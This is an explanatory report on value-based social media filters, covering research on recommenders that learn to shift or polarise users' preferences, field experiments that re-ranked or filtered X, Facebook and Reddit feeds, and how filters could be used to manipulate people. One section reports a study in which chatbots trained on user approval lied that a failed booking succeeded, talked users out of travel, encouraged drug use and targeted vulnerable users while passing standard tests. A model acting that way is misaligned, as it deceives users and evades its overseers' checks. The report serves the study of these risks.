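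Product development can resemble population-based training. A company might try several versions of a filter, none of which plans ahead, and keep the one whose users are most satisfied after three months. A version that happened to narrow its users' interests could score highest as a result. This extrapolates from a toy experiment, but it means that inspecting a filter's training method isn't enough to rule out an incentive to change what users want.

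As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues kept moving each copy of the program between separate environments so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had made earlier. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) shows how a system could act on the incentive. It describes a simulated recommender trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of actions earn the most reward. The recommender offered each user 30 articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. A strongly left-wing user, for instance, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that articles from the opposing side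 make people more partisan, so showing this user right-wing articles raised the chance of later clicks on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%.

With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the kind of user. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. It then switched to left-wing articles and got more clicks because it had made the users more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users and left centrists alone, since they could not be polarised in the simulation. It followed the same strategies with kinds of user that were absent from its training.

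A filter could presumably do something similar by hiding the reasonable people on the other side and letting the infuriating ones through.

The gain from the polarising strategy was surprisingly small. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. This is encouraging, because developers might avoid the problem with little loss of reward. But even this small advantage was enough for the software to settle on the polarising strategy every time the researchers retrained it.

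Kasirzadeh and Evans also define when a system exploits this opportunity, by comparing it with the same training in a world where recommendations have no effect on what people want. If the software would have learned to recommend something different there, it is exploiting its influence over the user. Nobody can run this comparison on real people, but it distinguishes a feed that users happen to outgrow from one that gained by changing them.

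### Predicting a shift before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that developers predict how a new recommender would change people before releasing it. The developers train a model on records of what earlier recommenders offered each user and what the user chose, so that it can predict how preferences usually change in response to what people see. They then simulate the same users' next choices under the new recommender and track the predicted changes in their preferences.

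They also need to decide which changes are a cause for concern. Carroll and his co-authors define a few "safe shifts" that developers are willing to trust, instead of trying to list the bad ones, and treat any large departure from these shifts as suspicious. This creates a trust region, where a system may operate because its designers have some confidence in it. One safe shift is no change. Another is the change that would occur if users saw random recommendations, which approximates how people would develop without a recommender.

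The researchers measure the departure by estimating how much users would have valued the items they chose under the new recommender if their preferences had followed a safe shift. If the recommender has changed users a lot, its results will score well on their current preferences and badly on the preferences they would have had under a safe shift. The researchers can also train the recommender to maximise a score that includes all three valuations, which penalises it for moving users outside the trust region.

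The test used simulated users whose preferences could move around a circle. In two areas of the circle users behaved more predictably, so there was more to gain by drawing them there. The table shows how much users valued the items they chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
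| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, planning ahead produced the most engagement but did worst on both other measures. It drove most users to the same part of the circle, and the short-term recommender pushed them the same way, though less strongly. With the penalty, planning ahead best protected users' starting preferences, so a long horizon makes a system better at achieving whatever the developers reward and isn't harmful in itself.

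For the long-term recommender, engagement fell by about 30% (from 7.49 to 5.28). The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

The researchers computed these figures using full knowledge of how the simulated users worked, which no developer would have. Estimates from the learned model still ranked the penalised long-term recommender above the unpenalised one, but some were far off. The model estimated the unpenalised recommender's score in the last column at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. The method would therefore be more useful for comparing two filters than for certifying that one is harmless.

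It also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and behaviour alone can't confirm that assumption, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a simulation in which the recommender would act on its incentive, and that researchers had yet to measure how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

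Unlike recommenders, which can only choose among existing items, chatbots can write whatever pleases their users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. The starting model had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds of further training, it learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement, and to agree with political views however extreme.

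In the setting closest to a filter judged by complaints, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In some cases it learned to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, because a user who no longer wants to travel won't complain about a missing ticket.

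The researchers tried to prevent this by having a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, removing them stopped the lies, but the chatbot more often talked users out of booking. The second model could recognise false statements but was much worse at recognising nudges.

Only some users are easy to influence in this way, so the researchers also tested therapy conversations in which just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from background details and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It scored the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training. A personalised filter has more information about each user than this chatbot had, so an average across all users could easily miss harm to a few.

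These results come from settings that the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour, with no real users. Williams and his co-authors argue that the design is still informative because feedback like this from a small minority of real people would be enough to produce the same behaviour. That seems plausible, but such a minority might not have the same effect amid the messier feedback of a real product.

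Existing chatbots are known for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with and flattering the user. Carroll and colleagues cite it, along with clickbait, as a documented case that fits their theory. Two papers from November 2026 make it weaker evidence. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measures sycophancy after each stage of training in several models. It finds that most of it comes from the earlier stages, when a model learns to predict text and imitate sample answers, and less from training on people's preferences. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examines the preference data directly and finds that people favour the more validating answer mainly when agreement is appropriate, which counts against the general claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

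The second paper is less reassuring about personalised software. It reports that personalisation had the largest effect of the influences it measured on a model already in use. It also reports that when a language model turns an aim such as supportiveness into grading rules, the rules can reward agreement over correction. A value-based filter is personalised and often relies on a language model's grades, so it could become biased towards agreeable posts even without being trained on its user's approval.

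*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users consider a chatbot's flattery a deliberate business decision to keep them engaged, and that some who notice it stop conversing with the chatbot and use it only for practical tasks. These are users' impressions, not measurements of whether their preferences changed. They suggest that influence can drive customers away, which would weaken a company's incentive to influence them. But a filter's influence is much harder to notice than flattery.

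Although it argues for personalisation, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what people want towards its own objectives and then appears to serve their wishes.

### Which changes would be wrong

The numbers in the invented example could also describe a harmless change. Suppose somebody takes up cricket and the filter fills her feed with it. She is bored for ten days while she learns the rules, then enjoys it more than anything she watched before. Few people would want software to prevent this kind of learning. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that, in their own examples, changing the story but keeping the mathematics can make an influence seem desirable. A filter therefore needs a further standard for judging which changes are legitimate.

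The choice of standard can reverse the result. If the narrowing feed did better after day ten only because the user's preferences had changed, the two feeds score as follows over 100 days.

| Preferences used to judge all 100 days | Varied feed | Narrowing feed |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user has on each day | 60 | 77 |
| Those the user had at the start | 60 | 50 |
| Those the user has at the end | 60 | 80 |

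Judging a filter by its user's initial preferences seems safest because the filter gets no credit for changing them, but this standard holds people to whatever they wanted when they signed up. If Nora installed the filter in a month when she couldn't face news about nursing homes, it would still be hiding that news from her years later. The standard also doesn't reliably prevent unwanted changes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and, when he hated it, keep him at it because he had originally wanted it so much.

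Natural drift, the second of the safe shifts, allows people to change as they would have without the system. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that this standard penalises changes people welcome. One of them dislikes mushrooms and would like to enjoy them. A feed of recipes that brought this about would depart from natural drift, even though its user wanted the change. The standard can also be too permissive. If a man's friends are drawing him into a conspiracy theory, he will drift towards it without a filter, and a filter that follows his natural drift will adapt to his new beliefs.

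It is also unclear what "without the system" means for a filter. If Nora switches hers off, she gets the platform's engagement ranking, which may also change what she wants. Random recommendations avoid the ranking's influence, but nobody reads a random feed, so they are a poor guide to how a person would naturally develop.

A third standard is later endorsement, which accepts a change if the person is glad of it afterwards. People often judge a demanding teacher this way. But successful manipulation can itself produce this approval. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob wants never to see conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a believer. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who always wants to see them. Under this standard, converting him counts as a success. Later approval would be more convincing if the person gave it after seeing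 what the filter had hidden, although a converted Bob might dismiss that material.

Ashton and Franklin would ask people about their meta-preferences, including how they are willing to be changed. Most people are happy to change by gaining knowledge or experience, but don't want somebody else to change them without permission. The researchers suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would affect a user and ask for consent before showing it, a little like the age ratings and warnings on films. Nora might say that she would like to become calmer about nursing homes but not indifferent to them.

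This approach best distinguishes the cricket fan from the user whose interests have narrowed, because each can say in advance which change they would accept. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could try to change the meta-preferences instead. Suppose Nora's filter lets through many posts praising people who guard their peace of mind by avoiding the news. She may come to approve of looking away, and a filter that hides the stories would then respect both her preferences and her meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but they leave open how easily a recommender could change them.

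Asking for consent also requires reliably predicting how a post will affect a particular person, which no existing method can do. And some experiences, such as a serious illness, change people's priorities in ways they couldn't have judged beforehand.

Under the most cautious proposal from Carroll and colleagues, a system may influence people only if every version of them that it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as having no system. This avoids choosing between a person's earlier and later selves. It protects Bob, since his original self would object to the conspiracy theories. In many cases, though, the only policy that passes is to do nothing, which for a filter means hiding nothing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards and found that each either permits some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They are still mildly optimistic,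 because people can help friends whose wishes are changing even though they have no theory of how to do it.

### How strong the incentive is likely to be

A sceptic can accept the model but doubt that it describes real filters. In the invented example, narrowing does better than variety only after 15 days, so software trained on reactions from a single day or week would keep offering variety. Developers who look further ahead often give later rewards less weight. If they weight each day at less than about 90% of the day before, variety does better over any period.

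Real data are also noisy. To learn that narrowing improves its results, software has to connect a user's good mood in March with posts it hid in February, although her job, her health and the news have changed since. The experiments give this view some support. Most of the ordinary learning methods that Krueger's team tested did not respond to the incentive. When Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, the training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm.

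But their main results came from conversations of one or two steps, so a short horizon didn't prevent the harm. Some kinds of influence increase a system's reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the user trust the feed less later. A system optimized only for the next step will choose clickbait every time, while a longer horizon will teach it to avoid clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some harmful incentives but creates others, so no single length is safe.

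The protection that noise gives depends on who runs the filter. Suppose that a change in users' preferences raises the share of satisfied days from 60% to 61%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, developers would need about 38,000 independent yes-or-no answers from each of two groups. A large platform can collect that many in a day once the change has had time to develop. A filter that learned from one person's daily answers would need more than a century. So a filter that runs on the user's device and learns only from that user has far less opportunity to find such a small advantage than one that a platform tunes on millions of people.

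A filter with fixed weights, such as the sliders that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested, doesn't learn from its user's reactions. It can't learn that changing what the user wants would make them easier to please, unless its developers choose the weights by comparing results.

Even so, weakening the incentive doesn't guarantee that users' preferences will stay the same. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing a system's incentive to change people doesn't give it an incentive to leave them unchanged. A slider that Nora set once could still gradually reduce her interest in whatever it hides. To test whether real filters have such effects, researchers would have to measure people's values before and after they use one, with a questionnaire that the filter doesn't learn from. They would then have to compare any changes with those in similar people who didn't use the filter.

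## What field experiments show when feeds are filtered

Simulations can show why a filter might gain by changing its users, but not how much real people change. Three recent experiments altered people's own feeds on X, Facebook or Reddit for between ten days and six months, and used surveys to measure the effects on their attitudes and mood. The researchers moved, hid or added posts by standards they had chosen, such as whether a post was insulting, rather than by each user's own values, so the results apply to value-based filters only by analogy.

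### Changing a feed without the platform's help

Platforms can test a new ranking on millions of users, but outside researchers used to need a company's cooperation to run such tests. Now they can use a browser extension, a small program that people add to their web browser. When someone opens X on a computer, X's server sends the browser a batch of posts, and the extension can change the batch before the person sees it.

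*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an elaborate version, in which an extension collected the first few dozen posts and sent their text to the researchers' server. Software there scored each post, and the server returned a new list with posts reordered, removed or added. Advertisements and posts without text stayed where the platform had put them.

Sending posts to a server for re-ranking takes time, and a slower feed might itself change people's behaviour. The researchers therefore sent the control group's posts to the server too and returned them unaltered. The server held each response for half a second in every group. The researchers also introduced the delay gradually over the two weeks before any re-ranking began.

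One of the method's main weaknesses is that it works only on computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones. A participant could see the filtered feed on her computer and the unfiltered one on her phone, so the measured effects are probably smaller than those of a filter that covered both.

Participants may also not resemble ordinary users. Stray's team contacted over 250,000 people to find 9,386 who used social media on a computer, installed the extension and kept it for at least a week. Of these, 62% were Democrats or leaned that way, and only 3,739 completed the final survey. The researchers found no sign that dropping out depended on which feed people had been given, so the groups can still be compared with each other.

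An experiment on a few thousand people scattered across a platform can't show how writers would respond to a change in everyone's feed. If X ranked all feeds by how constructive the posts were, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. Stray and his co-authors expect this to increase the benefits. It might, but writers could also learn to imitate whatever the software scores highly.

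### Five ways to rank a feed

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was partly a competition. (Jonathan Stray, who led it, also led the 2022 review *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*.) Researchers submitted ideas for feeds that might improve relations between opposing groups, and a panel of experts judged them. The organisers built three of the entries and added two rankers of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the American presidential election, each participant had either the platforms' usual ranking or one of these five on Facebook, X and Reddit:

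- Uprank Bridging moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning. The scores came from Perspective, a set of text classifiers made by Google's Jigsaw unit, which also helped to fund the experiment.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same scores but also moved items down for insults, attacks on people's identity, moral outrage and similar traits.
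- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the posts with ones that cut against party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative expressing support for a Democratic politician.
- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with others that a language model predicted both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings, matched to topics already in the person's feed. These made up at most 15% of the posts.

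The two bridging rankers moved each item by an average of about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50. The scoring was less reliable than the rankers' names suggest. The team dropped a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly detected long comments, and never systematically checked the model that chose posts for Diverse Approval.

### A small fall in polarisation

The main aim was to reduce affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each side from 0 to 100. The average gap in this experiment was about 40 points. Across all five rankers, it shrank by 1.5 points relative to the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3-point fall to no change.

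The researchers had committed in advance to a broader index, which also covers how comfortable people are having friends from each party. That index fell by 0.027 standard deviations (confidence interval roughly 0.004 to 0.05), enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile. The result is statistically significant by the usual standard, but it was one of ten main outcomes in the original plan and would probably not remain significant after a strict correction for testing that many.

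The table gives each ranker's effects. The first two columns are in standard deviations and the others in minutes a day on a computer. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation | Quality of experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | 0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | 0.48* | −0.22* |
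| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | 0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | 0.06 | −0.51* | 0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | 0.19 | −0.04 |

Polarisation fell with every ranker, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to show whether any ranker worked better than another. The consistency is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the overall result doesn't depend on one design that happened to work.

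The researchers found no significant effect on wellbeing, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about how far the other party supports it. People also didn't get better at telling real headlines from altered ones, even when Add News had shown them more news. They did become slightly more likely to say that most people can be trusted, by 1.7 points out of 100.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The survey asked whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something they considered bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers account for most of the decline. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's summary for general readers, suggests that news about the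 other side may be depressing, and that the rankers hadn't gone through the testing a company would do. Challenging Stereotypes also replaced political posts with posts from accounts people didn't follow, so it may have removed posts they valued.

### What happened to engagement

The team's main claim about engagement is that time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. Participants spent about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X, counting only time on their computers. If better ranking can increase use, platforms have less excuse not to adopt it.

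These averages may be wrong, though. They are almost identical to the ones the paper gives for the two bridging rankers alone, and the averages for likes, comments and other reactions match exactly, which looks like a mistake in the draft. A simple average of the five separate effects on time spent on X is only 0.13 minutes, because Diverse Approval cut time there by half a minute. So some of the rankers increased use of X, but the experiment doesn't show that prosocial ranking generally does.

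The evidence is stronger for the more modest claim that these rankers reduce platform use only slightly. Across the three platforms combined, only Diverse Approval had a significant effect, reducing use by 0.3 minutes from about eight and a half. Meta saw a far larger drop when it tried feeds closer to chronological order. However, the extension couldn't record what people did on their phones.

### Ten days with less hostility, or more

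In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) had already tried a narrower change on the feeds of 1,256 X users. Their software looked for posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, much as Bernstein and his co-authors had proposed. For ten days, some participants saw fewer of these posts and others saw more.

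Participants who saw fewer of these posts became less polarised by 2.1 points on the 100-point thermometer, and those who saw more became more polarised by a similar amount. Enjoyment of a novel feed is a less likely explanation for the result because the same software produced opposite effects depending on how the researchers set it.

People often describe the effect as equal to three years of change. According to Stray and colleagues, affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year over the last four decades, so 2.1 points equals 3.5 years of change, and the 1.5 points in their own experiment equals two and a half. The comparison is correct but makes the effect sound larger than it is, because 0.6 points a year is small relative to a gap of about 40 points. It doesn't mean that ten days of filtering reversed the causes of division among Americans since 2021.

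Stray's team also compares its result with one-off exercises designed to reduce polarisation, such as watching a video or talking to a member of the other party. The average effect of these exercises is several times larger, at 5.4 points, but it tends to wear off, while a feed can keep affecting people for as long as they use it. Participants took their last survey while they still had the altered feeds, so the team goes too far in calling the effect of changing an algorithm permanent. Nobody knows how soon participants' feelings would have returned to normal afterwards.

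Not every change to a feed has such effects. Meta's experiments during the 2020 election and a more recent experiment on X's feed found no change in affective polarisation. The Challenge's organisers think Meta found none because it tested different changes, such as chronological order and fewer reshared posts. If they are right, the criterion for choosing posts matters more than how much the feed is reshuffled. That matters for value-based filters because they use yet another criterion.

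### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that removing insults from the feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit users made them feel worse, even though this sounds like the safest kind of filtering. They report the experiment in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a University of Warwick working paper.

The researchers designed the experiment to find out whether hiding hostile content does people more good or harm. People who see fewer insults may come to believe that the world is kinder and less prejudiced than they had thought, and such beliefs tend to go with better mental health. But people also use social media for company. Even an unpleasant argument shows them that others are present and care about the same things, so hiding it could leave them lonelier. Seeing strangers behave badly may also help people think well of themselves by comparison.

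The extension hid any post or comment that Perspective predicted at least a third of people would consider toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive somebody out of a discussion. For half of the treated group, it also hid posts that described opponents as inferior or less than human. When it hid a post, the ones below moved up. The same happened with hidden comments on X and Reddit, but on Facebook, the words "Deleted comment" appeared in their place.

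Because losing posts could upset people whatever the posts contained, the researchers divided the control group in two. One half saw everything, while the extension hid posts at random from the other half, at roughly the rate it hid toxic ones from the treated group. Participants filled in standard questionnaires on anxiety and depression at the start, after six weeks and after twelve. The researchers ran the experiment twice, during the 2024 election campaign and in the summer of 2025.

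The filter removed almost all toxic items, which made up 7.75% of what the control group saw and 0.05% of what the treated group saw. After six weeks, the treated group's symptoms of anxiety and depression had risen by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the control group (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.25), or 0.7 points on the 21-point anxiety scale and 0.9 on the 24-point depression scale. At the start, 31% of participants had scored above the usual cut-off for moderate symptoms on at least one scale, and the filter raised this share by 12 percentage points. At twelve weeks, symptoms were still 0.13 standard deviations higher, though that estimate is less precise.

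Hiding about 6% of items at random had no detectable effect on symptoms, so the harm seems to have come from losing toxic posts in particular. The lack of effect is mildly reassuring about a filter's random mistakes, but it doesn't apply to mistakes that all fall on one subject, like the missing stories about Nora's nursing home.

### Why a calmer feed might make people lonelier

The treated group's beliefs about the world hardly changed. Its members thought discrimination was about as common as before and expected other people to be about as generous. So the experiment found no evidence of the first effect, a more benign view of the world.

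Loneliness, however, rose by 0.34 standard deviations. This figure comes from about 170 people in the second run only, because the researchers added the question too late for the first run's six-week survey. When they included the available data from the first run, the estimate fell to 0.21, which was still significant. People also had a slightly less favourable view of themselves compared with others, but that result was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Anger and the fear of missing out hardly changed.

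Other comparisons fit the explanation that people missed the company. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary accounts, which probably belonged to friends and acquaintances, than from pages and public figures. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussions are organised around topics rather than personal ties. These groups may also differ in other ways, so the comparisons support the explanation but don't prove it.

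Perhaps most surprisingly, the filter hid more toxic political posts supporting the user's own side than the other. Depending on the platform, 37% to 48% of these posts supported the user's side, 9% to 15% supported the other, and the rest were unclear. Much of what the filter hid was therefore people on the user's side being rude about their opponents. A user might find such posts unpleasant and still feel less alone for having seen them.

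### How much to trust the Warwick result

The claim that hiding insults harms mental health is surprising, and a single experiment with 664 people is not enough to establish it. More than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled are missing from the main analysis, mostly because they didn't complete the six-week survey or had no recorded activity with the extension. People dropped out of both groups at similar rates.

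The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and his co-authors cite an experiment in which giving up Facebook for four weeks improved people's wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. If both results are right, hiding about one item in twelve did more harm than quitting Facebook did good. This is possible, since quitting Facebook has many effects that may partly cancel out, but it is a reason for caution.

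The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested this more directly. Its ranker that pushed toxic posts down the feed changed wellbeing by 0.003 standard deviations, and the confidence interval rules out a decline close to 0.15. The two results can both be correct, because the ranker left toxic posts in the feed for anyone who scrolled far enough, and the survey measured good spirits and energy, not symptoms of anxiety and depression. If the ranking method explains the difference, demoting a post may be considerably better for users' wellbeing than removing it, but nobody has compared the two methods using the same questions. The experiments also share software, funders and several researchers, so an independent team needs to repeat the Warwick study before anyone relies heavily on it.

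The study wasn't designed to measure how much people used the platforms. Participants didn't report switching from their computers to their phones, where they could have seen the hidden posts. An earlier experiment with similar software found that hiding toxic posts reduces engagement on the filtered platforms. In that experiment, people who used other social media spent more time there, mainly on sites the researchers classed as less toxic. So users may spend less time on a platform that hides insults, which helps to explain why engagement ranking tends to keep insults in feeds.

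Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms put a warning and a "view anyway" button on toxic posts, let users set their own thresholds, and moderate posts from friends less strictly. They don't conclude that platforms should stop moderating. They measured the effects on readers, not on the people whom toxic posts attack, and they cite evidence that reducing online hatred can reduce violence offline.

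### How close these filters come to a value-based one

The three experiments differed in most of the ways that matter to the dispute over value-based filters.

| | Stray and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues | Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Constructive posts moved up, hostile ones moved down, political posts replaced or news added | Hostile and antidemocratic posts shown less or more | Toxic posts and comments hidden |
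| Who chose the rule | The organisers and the competition's winners | The researchers | The researchers |
| What users knew | That they had an extension, but not which ranking | That they had an extension | That the study might improve their experience of social media |
| How long it ran | Up to six months | Ten days | Six weeks to the main survey, with another at twelve |

Of the rankers, Challenging Stereotypes used the most information about each person's views. Participants had answered questions about nine subjects, including abortion, immigration and climate change. The software used the answers to estimate where each person stood and find posts meant to surprise them, either because they would probably disagree with a post from a source they usually agreed with, or the reverse. A value-based filter would be more likely to hide those posts. Political opinions are also not the same as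 lasting values, since two people who both care most about security can disagree about immigration.

Add News was personal only in that it matched news to the topics in each person's feed. The other three rankers and the toxicity filter applied the same standard to everyone. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did rank feeds by people's own values, but only to test whether people could recognise the result.

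It is hard to predict how a value-based filter would have done in the Warwick experiment. If loneliness was the problem, the filter might cause less of it, because it would tend to keep posts from people who share the user's values, including some rude posts. But it might also cause more, by hiding posts from a friend or sister whose values differ. Because of the experiment, developers at least know to ask people who test a filter whether they feel lonelier.

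### Better off, or changed without noticing

Both sides can cite these results. Supporters of filtering can point out that the Challenge's feeds made people a little less hostile to their political opponents, with no measurable harm to their wellbeing and little loss of engagement. They can also argue that the Warwick study didn't test the kind of filter they want, because its participants hadn't asked for the filter, couldn't adjust it and didn't know what it hid.

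Critics can reply that software changed people's feelings about half the country without their knowing its purpose. Participants in the Challenge did not know which ranking they had been given. The Warwick researchers asked people whether their experience of social media had changed during the study, and those with the filter were no more likely to say it had. Their mental health had apparently got worse, but they didn't connect this with their feeds. Participants had agreed to take part in a study, but a platform could make the same changes without asking anyone.

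Critics have the stronger case on whether users notice filtering. The Warwick finding is direct evidence that software can hide about 8% of what people would otherwise see without their realising it. Until now, that claim had rested mostly on arguments about how feeds are designed. An operator who relied on complaints would have had no reason to change the Warwick filter.

But the change in people's attitudes doesn't seem to depend on secrecy. Stray and his co-authors cite an earlier experiment in which the economist Ro'ee Levy asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the other side. Those people knew what they were subscribing to, and polarisation still fell by 0.96 points. Some of the Challenge's team are now building tools that would let Bluesky users choose feeds like the ones they tested. If people who knowingly choose such a feed change as much as people who had it imposed on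 them, the complaint about hidden influence would be much weaker, at least for this kind of feed.

Whether the participants were better off depends on whose standard one uses. Stray's team say they want to make political conflict more constructive, not to get rid of it, and many people would share the goal of reducing hostility between parties. Yet the estimates suggest that about half of the improvement came from people feeling cooler towards their own side rather than warmer towards the other, which a committed party member might not welcome. Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarisation but also the largest negative effect on users' reported experience, so a company that kept whichever ranker its users liked best would have dropped it.

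The surveys in the Challenge did not include questions about whether participants would have accepted these changes beforehand or were glad of them afterwards. Researchers could easily add both questions to the next experiment.

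## How a filter could be used to manipulate people on purpose

The researchers who altered feeds on X, Facebook and Reddit wanted to reduce hostility or learn how feeds affect people, and they published what they did. Someone who controlled a value-based filter could alter feeds in much the same way to win an election or sell a product, without telling anyone. This differs from the unintended preference shifts that occur when software is optimized for a score, because here a person decides what others should think. The research on selection and opinion doesn't show that any operator has done this, but it gives some idea of how well such manipulation might work.

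### Who might do it

Five kinds of people or organisations could plausibly try, and they would differ in what they wanted and how much they controlled.

| Who | What they might want | What they would control |
|---|---|---|
| Platform owner | Votes, a favourable law, less criticism of the company | The filter, the ranking and the supply of posts |
| State | Loyalty at home, or division in another country | Whatever it can order or pressure a platform to hide |
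| Advertiser | Sales, or fewer people reading bad reviews | Nothing directly, unless the operator sells it influence |
| Maker of an independent filter | Money, or converts to a cause | Which of the platform's posts its users see |
| Someone who breaks into the filter | Any of these | Whatever the operator controls, until somebody notices |

A platform owner has the most power but also the most to lose, since many employees could leak the plan. A small company that makes a browser extension has fewer people who could expose a plan, but it reaches fewer users. An intruder might want the users' value profiles as much as the filter, because the profiles could be used to persuade the same people elsewhere.

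An operator also wouldn't have to influence everyone. *What would happen if twitter sent consequential messages*, a study of the "targeted messaging effect", considers a platform that contacts only the users who matter most to an outcome. In a close election, these might be a few thousand undecided voters.

### Why omissions are harder to answer than propaganda

Suppose Nora's state is about to vote on stricter inspections of nursing homes, and the owner of her filter has invested in a nursing home chain. If the owner sent her a leaflet against the inspections, she would at least know that somebody wanted her to vote no. The owner could instead have the filter hide one in five of the posts that support the inspections. Every post she still saw would be genuine, and fact-checkers would find nothing wrong with any of them.

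Opponents can answer a leaflet because they can read it. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) argues that a candidate can likewise answer a hostile television advertisement with another advertisement, but has no way to counteract a bias in the dominant search engine. (Robert Epstein, a psychologist, is not the Epstein who studied X's feed.) *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, from the same line of research, adds that search results and feeds disappear once people have seen them, leaving no record for the authorities.

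A value profile would let the operator choose more precisely what to hide. Propagandists have to guess which arguments will move a large audience, but the operator of Nora's filter has an estimate of what she cares about, and so of which arguments she would find hardest to dismiss. The profile also gives the operator an innocent explanation. If Nora discovers that posts about nursing homes are missing, the operator can say the filter was sparing her distress, as it was built to do.

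It is less clear how much the profile would add. In the AI persuasion study by Hackenburg and his colleagues, tailoring messages to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive. Epstein and Li say their research in progress shows that personalisation can "dramatically increase" the effect of biased search results, but that claim needs independent confirmation. Neither team tested a filter that hides posts according to a person's values.

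### Kokotajlo's persuasion tools

In 2020, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described what he calls persuasion tools, including software that tests political messages on different groups, chatbots retrained to argue for a cause, and programs that coach a person through a conversation with somebody they want to persuade. A value-based filter resembles what he calls feeders, which choose what information people receive. He considered selective reporting a much bigger problem than fake news.

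Kokotajlo expected these tools to improve because software can learn from millions of conversations with similar people and find out what works much faster than past propagandists could. He also thought modest improvements would matter. If a tool made a movement's ideas 10% more likely to spread from one person to the next, for instance, the difference would compound.

He expected societies to become somewhat worse at reasoning together, though he labelled this forecast speculation. He worried about even a small decline because it would make people worse at noticing and solving their other problems. He saw about a 5% chance that this was a more important cause than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

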